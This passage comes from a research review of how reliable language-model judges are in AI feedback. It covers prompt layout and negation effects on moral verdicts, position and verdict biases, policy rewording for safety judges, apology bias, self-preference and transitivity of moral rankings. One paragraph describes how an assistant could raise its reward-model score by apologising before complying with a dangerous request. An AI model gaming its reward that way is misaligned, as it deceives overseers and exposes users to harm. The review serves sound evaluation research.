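Changing the instructions can also change the verdict, even when the case stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three layouts for the same task. They asked for a verdict and then an explanation in the first, asked for the explanation first in the second, and moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message used to set a model's behavior, in the third. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. In a larger sample that included rewritten posts, pairs of layouts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time on average.

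GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the researchers repeated the same prompt, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the task's layout affects the verdict more than anything they changed in the stories. I put less weight on that ranking than they do.

The layout sample contained equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full dataset blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The layout tests therefore used a harder set of posts, so the effects of the two kinds of change may be more similar than they appear.

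Negating a statement gives a more exact test, because a model that agrees with one version should disagree with the other. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one of them, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The researchers collected 30 answers to each version.

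Disagreement with "should not" counted as support for the act. Four small open models supported the acts 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not". With the same change, average support rose from 25% to 34% among the American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones. Some single dilemmas shifted more. On the robbery dilemma, the American models' support rose from 40% to 98%.

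The small models rejected about three-quarters of the statements about robbery, whether positive or negative. They agreed with the positive statement 24% of the time and with the negative one 23% of the time. Rejecting the "should not" statement counted as supporting the act, so the resulting 77% support does not show that the wording made them favor robbery. People who read a sample of 198 responses from all the models confirmed that the count was misleading. Of the 102 responses counted as support for the act, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those opposed it.

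Rejecting both statements is coherent if one thinks the act is permissible but not required. The human coders found only one response of that kind. The study's most dramatic figure, 100% support among the small models, is for the statement that the man should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. That statement is more complicated and changes much more than the polarity.

### Separating position, answer word and verdict

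A model that rejects most statements might favour the word "disagree", the place where that word appears, or the act of rejecting. Huang designed an experiment to separate these explanations using yes-or-no questions. It covered ten models in 23 configurations, mostly different reasoning settings, and 1.35 million trials. Most of the 20 dilemmas came from work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who had found a much stronger yes-no bias in models than in people. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main comparison uses the other 18.

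The method starts with a pair of questions that differ in one word: do you approve of the rule-breaking act, or do you oppose it? "Yes" favours the act in the approve version and "no" favours it in the oppose version. Let p₊ be the probability that the model's answer favours the act when "yes" does so, and p₋ the probability when "no" does so. The apparent bias is the difference:

apparent bias = p₊ − p₋

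A model that always answers yes scores +1, a model that always answers no scores −1, and a model that treats the two questions as opposites scores 0.

The next step is to ask both questions again with the printed options reversed, as "no or yes". A pull toward a word stays with the word, while a pull toward a position now favours the other answer. If d₁ is the apparent bias with "yes" printed first and d₂ the bias with "no" printed first, then:

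- answer-word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. Huang splits this into an answer-word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, which implies d₂ was −0.49. The model strongly favored the word "no", even more so when "no" came last.

But these two steps can't separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for rejecting. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels, for example by telling the model to answer A for yes or B for no. The experiment used every combination of whether the question said approve or oppose, which letter meant yes, and which option came first, giving eight prompts for each dilemma. Averaging across them cancels any preference for a letter or a position. If the model still tends to affirm, whether affirming means approving or opposing, the remaining bias is verdict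 attachment, a pull toward the affirmative verdict itself.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the answer word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, from the prompts with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An audit that only compares the approve and oppose questions would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model in the experiment and Luna as one of the best. Such an audit can miss a large bias if another tendency cancels it. For example, a judge with no view on a dilemma might tend to affirm, but have an equally strong tendency to avoid the word "yes". It would say yes half the time to both questions, so its apparent bias would be zero. If the answers were letters instead of words, the aversion to "yes" would no longer apply, and the judge might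 affirm 70% of the time on both questions. Its answers would then favour the act in 70% of the approve trials but only 30% of the oppose trials, a bias of 0.40.

If Luna works this way, hiding an attachment of +0.42 would take an opposing pull of about −0.45 from the answer words. That assumes the attachment is as strong with words as with letters, which may be wrong because the extra step of translating yes into A could create some of the effect. Huang found the attachment with five sets of labels at three reasoning settings, and the fifteen estimates ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. But it shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, when Huang wrote a separate question about each course of action instead of swapping one verb. Luna's attachment is therefore well supported for the approve-or-oppose prompts but may not be a general trait of the model. The +0.04 estimate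 for Sonnet 4.5 is also uncertain, because so many of its answers were unusable that only 11 dilemmas were left to base it on.

These biases are strongest near a tie, as order effects are. Huang models the choice with the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance on the dilemma (estimated from separate ratings), m is its susceptibility to the wording, and s measures how gradually its choices change with its stance. For a model with m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, a stance of 0 gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, a bias of 0.24. A stance of 0.8 gives 0.99 and 0.97, a bias of 0.02. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but the bias is smaller in the second because its stance is further from 0.

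A model may show a small average bias, or a low flip rate, only because few dilemmas are close to a tie for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had little bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had little bias, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and the fitted curve suggests two large effects in opposite directions.

Verdict attachment matters for AI feedback mainly when a judge assesses one answer at a time, for example by deciding whether it breaches a principle. In the original constitutional method, the judge chooses between answers A and B, so there is no affirmative verdict to favour.

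### Rewording the principle

When a judge applies a constitution, the wording of its principles may also affect the verdict. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would hold pairs of answers fixed, reword a moral principle without changing its meaning, and count how many labels change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes paired wordings of a principle to test whether people endorse both, not whether a judge applies both in the same way.

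The closest evidence concerns safety policies for AI agents. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written policy and a record of an agent's actions, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", and moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators certified each rewrite as equivalent, checking its scope, its exceptions and who bore the burden of proof, among other things. The researchers also ran each original prompt three times so they could subtract the verdict changes that happen without rewording.

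Equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that background rate. Moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for three of the four main judges. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

In Weng and colleagues' data, a real change in the policy changed several times as many verdicts as a rewrite did, and changed them in the right direction. This is evidence against their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart. The 9.1% probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because half of the cases taken from the main benchmark were ambiguous, while only about a tenth of that benchmark is. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes under equivalent rewrites.

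Still, not all of the changes were on hard cases. Between 18% and 43% of all flips came from equivalent rewrites of cases where the human labels were clear. Some of these may be ordinary noise, since the share was 31% even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no excess changes.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a moral constitution. A one-sentence principle has no exceptions to move, so the most damaging rewrite doesn't apply, but short principles are often vague. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a judge told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm, or might include harm to feelings and reputation, and could switch between the two readings. They asked a panel of model judges whether rules applied to 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots, and found that revising ambiguous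 rules made the panel agree significantly more often. This shows that wording matters, but the revised rules weren't equivalent to the originals, because they settled questions that the originals left to the judge.

Some developers rely on wording to change labels. The refinement prompt in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) shows a model the comparisons that a principle gets wrong and asks for a more precise version that fixes them without changing the correct judgments. When developers don't want labels to depend on phrasing, using many principles should help. If each label uses one of 16 principles drawn at random, as in Bai and colleagues' method, a badly worded principle would affect only about one label in 16.

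### Rewording the answers

The remaining change is to the style of one answer, while the case, the question and the principle stay the same. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this on safety comparisons with 11 judges, using 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse.

Researchers added features to models' answers that should make no difference to safety. In one version, the answer opened with an apology. For example, a model asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real writes "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the tweets. In other versions, the answer cited a made-up source, ended with an offer of further help, or said the same thing at greater length.

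In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy of itself that had the extra feature, so the right verdict was a tie. In a more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added the feature to all of its answers. The table gives the results for apologies in percentage points, averaged over both orders of the answers. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the apology.

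| Judge | Preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate between two models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The first column is alarming but easy to misread, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a very slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. When the answers differ in substance, the effect falls to 15 points or less, which is still enough to change which of two similar models looks safer. Using a larger judge offers little protection, since GPT-4o was slightly more susceptible than GPT-4o Mini in both tests. These judges are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

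The other features had smaller effects in the realistic test. Adding an offer of further help or making the answer longer each moved win rates by at most about 2 points. Saito and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 strongly preferred longer answers. The results may differ because longer answers usually say more, whereas here the meaning stayed the same. Made-up sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat that as a bias, but it may be good judgment, because a false claim with a fake citation is more likely to mislead people than the same claim without one.

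A judge's preference for apologies could do more harm in training than a position bias of the same size. Randomizing the order of the answers turns position bias into noise, but the apology stays in the text used to train the reward model. If apologetic answers win more comparisons than they should, the reward model can learn to score apologies highly, and the assistant can then raise its score by apologizing before it complies with a dangerous request.

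## Do judges favour answers they wrote themselves?

In AI feedback, the judge is often the model in training or a closely related one. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists constitutional AI among the methods in which one model both writes and evaluates text, an overlap that puts the evaluator's neutrality in doubt. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the model in training judged its own moral arguments and came to write in the register it rewarded.

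A judge's preference for its own text matters only when the two answers have different authors, for example when the judge compares another model's answer with its own rewrite of that answer.

### Deserved and undeserved wins

Choosing its own answer doesn't count as self-preference if that answer was better. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should win most of its comparisons, so a high win rate alone doesn't show self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 60 times. Independent graders then decide which answer in each pair was better. All three rows below are consistent with the judge picking its own answer 60 times.

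| Pairs in which the judge's answer was better | Judge picked its own when it was better | Judge picked its own when it was worse | Wins above or below what it deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 57 of 75 | 3 of 25 | −15 |
| 60 | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 0 |
| 40 | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | +20 |

The judge in the top row underrates its own answers, and the judge in the bottom row overrates them. When its own answer was the worse one, the bottom-row judge still picked it 40% of the time. This doesn't establish self-preference, because the judge may be bad at judging those questions no matter who wrote the answers.

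*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing control by replacing the judge's worse answer with a similarly bad one from another model, while keeping the judge, the question and the better answer the same. If a judge picks its own worse answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points come from a preference for its own text.

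### Recognition and predictability

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them.

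Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same linear relationship between recognising their own summaries and preferring them. The researchers take this as evidence that the training procedure didn't create the link. However, training for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices overall, which could have moved both scores together. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with the model that wrote it, then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The other set showed no clear effect, and neither did Llama 2.

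Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. A model usually assigns high probability to the words in its own text, which means the text has low perplexity, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. They used conversations in which people had voted for the better of two models' answers. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers.

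If this explanation is right, the bias can affect constitutional labels even when both answers come from the judge's own model, because one answer will usually be more predictable than the other.

Wataoka and colleagues also reported a very large bias in GPT-4. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs in which they preferred the other one. The researchers measure self-preference as the difference, 0.52. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and GPT-4 picked its own in 2,012, only 2.3 percentage points more often. When one side's answers are usually much better, the pairs it loses tend to be close, and an impartial judge that makes mistakes will wrongly pick that side in many of them. The 0.52 therefore probably overstates GPT-4's self-preference by a lot.

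### Holding quality fixed

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions whose answers a computer can check, so it does not rely on human votes. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. On mathematics questions where exactly one answer was correct, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 97% of the time when it picked its own. The researchers conclude that strong models mostly favour themselves for good reason. But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge.

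The 97% is weak evidence that the model judges well. If its own answer is correct in, say, 96 of 100 such pairs, a judge that always picked its own answer would be right 96% of the time.

The 86% is also hard to interpret, because a model that makes an error when solving a problem may miss the same error when grading it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this experiment and three other earlier ones, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table gives some of the individual results.

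| Judge and task | How often it picked its own worse answer | Excess over similarly bad answers by other models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat requests | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

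The excesses behind the 10.4% vary widely, with some negative and others around 20 points. The largest models still showed substantial self-preference on general knowledge. The GPT-4 row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, but its result is the opposite of theirs. GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries less often than it picked other models' worse summaries. That row is based on only 59 examples, and another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse. The result was similar on a second set of articles.

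An undeserved win produces a wrong training label whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Disguising who wrote an answer can't help a judge that would miss the same error whoever wrote it.

Studies of whether judges favour answers from related models need a similar control. *Who Judges Matters*, in which no model judged its own text, compared judges and answers from four families of open models on general chat prompts. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than it supported other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so the paper also compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. For Yi answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore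 got 7.6 points more support from their own judge than from the others, and the average difference across all four families was 6.7 points.

Predictability seems to account for much of this preference. The judge assigned text from its own family about twice the probability per token that it assigned text from other families, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference remained among the texts to which each judge assigned the highest probability. The remaining preference was clear for programming but barely present for health questions. Self-preference was stronger when the judge identified an answer as its own, so recognition may contribute too.

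Studies that use outside graders also find some self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality with human expert ratings and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers.

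### What happens when the prompt names the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Each model then rated all the selections from 1 to 7, with no label showing which model had made them.

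Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below the others. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but this was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary between judges.

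Labels changed the scores much more. Judges gave a selection about 4.9 on average when the prompt called it "your own" and 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label, and whether the label was true made almost no difference.

Labels that use a model's name may have less effect. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the model names on plans for defending computer networks, and putting an evaluator's own name on a plan changed that evaluator's score by 0.0 on average. A judge may connect a name such as "Claude" with itself less readily than it does the words "your own".

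Anthropic also tested whether models rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, larger for Sonnet 4.6, and larger still for the small Haiku 4.5. Developers who collect AI feedback can easily avoid this particular effect because they seldom need to tell the judge who wrote an answer.

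### Evidence from safety judgments

None of those experiments involved moral verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle child-safety risks, in which several models judged whether answers were acceptable. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and for how often each answering model failed, judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

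*MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign that judges were lenient toward their own model family in mental-health counselling, but its test could easily have missed it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful, and they agreed on 60% of the replies by GPT-3.5 and 62% of those by Gemini 2.5. If each judge were lenient toward its own family, they would disagree more often about both sets of replies, so similar rates of agreement don't rule out a bias in both judges.

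There seems to be no published test of whether a judge that applies a constitution is more lenient toward answers it wrote. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview assesses how well the model's conduct adheres to its constitution, but not how fairly the model judges its own answers.

Chen and colleagues expect self-preference to carry over to subjective tasks because its causes lie in how a model works and how developers trained it. This is most plausible for predictability, since a judge's own phrasing should be as predictable to it in a moral argument as in a solution to an equation. Roytburg and colleagues' results partly support this. Their control removed about 99% of the measured self-preference in mathematics, but only 79% on chat requests and 68% on truthfulness questions. However, it removed all of it in news summarising, which is also subjective. The effect sizes from these tasks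 are therefore a poor guide to moral comparisons.

### A judge's own text and its own moral view

In moral comparisons, a judge that picks its own answer may be favouring its own text or its own moral view. Suppose its answer defends a doctor who helped a terminally ill patient to die, and another model's answer condemns the doctor. A judge that favours the view would also pick a defence of the doctor by any other author, and might reject an essay of its own that condemned the doctor.

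An experiment could separate a judge's preference for its own text from its preference for one side by having the judge and another model each write a defence and a condemnation. For example, the judge might pick its own text 55% of the time when both texts take the same side, and the defence 80% of the time when one model wrote both. If the two effects add up on the log-odds scale, the judge would pick its own defence over the other model's condemnation 83% of the time, but its own condemnation over the other model's defence only 23% of the time. An ordinary test of self-preference would include only the first of these comparisons, so researchers could wrongly attribute the whole result to authorship.

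Human graders don't solve this problem, because they have moral views too. If most of them condemn the doctor, every win for a judge's answer that defends the doctor will look undeserved. A better control would replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that takes the same side. Roytburg and colleagues did something similar in one check, using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent with their main ones, though less precise.

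The four texts might also differ in quality. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a language-model judge tended to rate arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they contradicted the debaters' prior beliefs. A model may therefore write a better essay for the side it doesn't favour, so an experimenter would need other judges' verdicts on the same texts to account for differences in quality.

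A judge makes a mistake if it favours its own text over an equally good one. It is harder to say when favouring its own moral view is a mistake, because nobody can compare moral arguments without some view of what matters. The swap test won't detect favouritism towards a moral view. If the label is supposed to apply a constitution, the judge's view is a problem when the people who wrote the constitution would disagree with it. Where their principles don't settle the case, the judge's own view may decide the label. This can happen even if the judge's own model wrote both answers, because one may express that view more fully.

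## How often do moral comparisons form a cycle?

If a judge's moral view decides its labels, those labels should at least rank the options without cycles. But even a judge that chooses at random will avoid cycles much of the time, so a cycle rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance.

Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives eight possible sets of verdicts. Six of them match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that chose at random on each pair would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time.

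As the number of options grows, random verdicts become much less likely to produce a complete ranking. Seven options make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible sets of verdicts. Of these, 5,040 are rankings, so coin flips would yield a ranking about 0.24% of the time. Seven options also contain 35 triples, and about nine of them would form cycles if the verdicts were coin flips.

### Seven moral principles in pairs

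Wasson and colleagues ran the most direct test on moral comparisons, adapting a test that Regenwetter and colleagues had given to people. It uses seven principles from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to a few distinct concerns: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

Each principle is represented by a one-sentence description of a violation. At the most severe level, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike (fairness), a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty), and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty). The model is given two violations and answers "1" or "2" to indicate which is morally worse.

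The researchers wrote out all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. This gave 60 choice sets, each containing one model's 21 verdicts at one severity level in one order. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from the first token of the answer, so random sampling can't have caused the cycles they found.

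### Three models of choice

A probability of 0.60 for one option does not by itself count as a verdict for that option, so a set of probabilities can be tested for transitivity in several ways. Wasson and colleagues used three.

Under the weak utility model, choices follow one fixed ranking at least half the time on every pair. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), an earlier test of language models, calls this weak stochastic transitivity. A choice set fails this model if its majority verdicts contain a cycle. The high-certainty model raises the threshold to nine tenths, so the judge must also be decisive on every pair.

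In the random utility model, the judge draws from a mixture of transitive rankings each time it chooses, instead of using a single ranking. This could suit a judge meant to represent people with different moral priorities.

The first two rows below are the paper's own examples, and the third shows how strict the random utility model can be.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
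|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | pass | pass | fail |

In the first row, the judge agrees with the ranking ABC at least half the time on each pair, so the weak utility model holds. But if the judge were drawing rankings and always put A above B and B above C, every ranking it drew would also have A above C, and the last number would be 1.00.

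The majority verdicts in the second row form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can produce exactly these percentages. The judge could draw ABC 40% of the time and BCA, CAB and CBA 20% of the time each. A would then beat B 60% of the time, because A ranks above B in ABC and CAB. By the same calculation, B would beat C and C would beat A 60% of the time each.

The judge in the third row is almost perfectly consistent but still fails the test. A loses to B in 1% of draws and B loses to C in 1%, so the judge passes only if A loses to C in at most 2%. A loses to C in 3%.

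### What the five models did

Of the 60 choice sets, 36 passed the weak utility model, 8 passed the high-certainty model and 13 passed the random utility model. No language model passed any of these three tests on all 12 of its sets. The last column counts the cycles listed in the paper's appendix for the sets that failed the weak utility model.

| Model | Weak utility, of 12 sets | High certainty, of 12 | Random utility, of 12 | Cycles, of 420 triples |
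|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Wasson and colleagues fairly conclude that the models showed only partial and unstable transitive structure, but the models' judgments were still far more transitive than chance would produce. The models produced a complete ranking in 36 out of 60 sets, while coin flips would have done so in about one set out of 400. Across all the sets, 39 of 2,100 triples were cycles, or 1.9%, compared with 25% by chance.

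In 15 of the 24 sets that failed the weak utility model, only one of the 35 triples formed a cycle, and reversing a single verdict would have produced a complete ranking. Llama 4 had the worst set, with five cycles.

The test doesn't account for the model's confidence in each verdict, so a cycle of three near-ties at 0.51 counts the same as a cycle of three verdicts at 0.95. A moral judge could hardly avoid cycles among near-ties, but a cycle at 0.95 would mean that the model confidently made three judgments that can't all fit one ranking.

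The low score on the random utility model is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign that the language models were rarely drawing on several rankings of moral principles, but at least some of the failures occurred because the random utility model is so strict. In its most decisive set, Llama 4 put all seven principles in one order, with at least 90% probability on every pair, and still failed the random utility model, much like the third row of the examples.

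Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) are more favourable to the idea of a mixture in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open models every pair from a list of 50 characters in the Moral Machine experiment and asked which person a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

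They then tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain such results, and rejected that explanation for nearly every combination of model and task. They still rejected it when they looked at one wording of the prompt and one order of the options at a time. A mixture of noisy rankings often predicted the models' choices better, although a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral task.

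These findings can both be true. Chawla and colleagues ask whether several rankings predict choices better than one does, while Wasson and colleagues ask whether any mixture reproduces the probabilities exactly. (The names add some confusion, because Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for a single noisy ranking.)

Neither result shows that cycles are common. The test that rejected the single ranking requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A judge that picks A over B with probability 0.90, B over C with probability 0.80, and A over C with probability 0.70 violates that rule, but its majority verdicts contain no cycle.

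### A different ranking in each order

The order of the options was a bigger problem than the cycles. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. Swapping the order changed either the ranking of the principles or the list of cycles in 26 of them. In eight, it changed whether the set passed the weak utility model. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, giving the same result in both orders at three of its six severity levels.

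Some of these changes in ranking were much larger than two neighbouring principles trading places, which is enough to count as a change. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok each had one severity level at which swapping the order of the options flipped 20 of the 21 verdicts, producing two rankings that were almost exact opposites. All six of those choice sets satisfied the weak utility model.

Grok passed the high-certainty model in only one set, at the highest severity level with the options in reversed order. In that set, the ambassador's joke about Americans ranked as the worst of the seven violations, and the man stopping his wife from leaving home ranked as the least wrong. In the original order, the man came first and the ambassador last.

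A judge can therefore be transitive, and even decisive, when moral content has little effect on its choices. Suppose the researchers always list the seven principles in the same order, so that fairness comes before liberty in every pair, liberty before loyalty, and so on. A judge that always picks the first situation will then produce a perfect ranking that matches the list, and swapping the two situations in each pair will reverse it. This may be part of what happened here, though position alone can't explain why the rankings differed between models and severity levels.

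### The ranking that averaging produces

Researchers often average a model's answers over many scenarios before they describe its moral priorities. To test the effect of this, Wasson and colleagues averaged a model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, which came from six severity levels and two orders. The averages for GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok then satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model. All four models now ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as most people did in the human test.

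The researchers call this tidy ranking an artifact of averaging. Gemini's results are the strongest evidence for this, because none of its 12 sets satisfied the random utility model but its average did.

That result is less surprising than it looks. If each of the 12 sets fits the random utility model, meaning it comes from a mixture of rankings, their average must fit too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. The average can also fit the model when individual sets do not.

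Under the weak utility model, averaging sets that each fit a ranking can produce a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90 in one set, and 0.20, 0.90 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking ABC and the second fits BCA, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Something like this seems to have happened with Llama 4. Its averaged verdicts contained 11 cycles among 35 triples, which is more than coin flips would produce and more than twice as many as in its worst single set.

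Wasson and colleagues also report that, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's averaged ranking matched none of its individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's appendix shows that GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders. DeepSeek and Grok each had one set that differed from the average only in the order of two neighbouring principles. An exact match is a strict test, since there are 5,040 possible rankings.

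The averaged ranking may also reflect the vignettes more than the principles. When people rated how wrong each violation was, they rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation at every severity level. Averaged over the six levels, their ratings put physical care and sanctity at the top and authority and loyalty at the bottom, as do the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The models may rank physical care above loyalty on average simply because violations such as whipping a pony are worse than violations such as a coach celebrating with the opposing team.

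The average estimates which violations a model tends to judge worse across many questions, and averaging cancels much of the position bias. But it doesn't establish that the model follows that ranking on any particular pair, and each training label records a verdict on one pair.

### Limits of the moral test

The study covers only five models. The researchers excluded Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities, and they switched off reasoning because they couldn't read the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Models that reason before answering may reach different verdicts, so these results apply best to judges that answer immediately, like the basic version of the judge in *Constitutional AI*.

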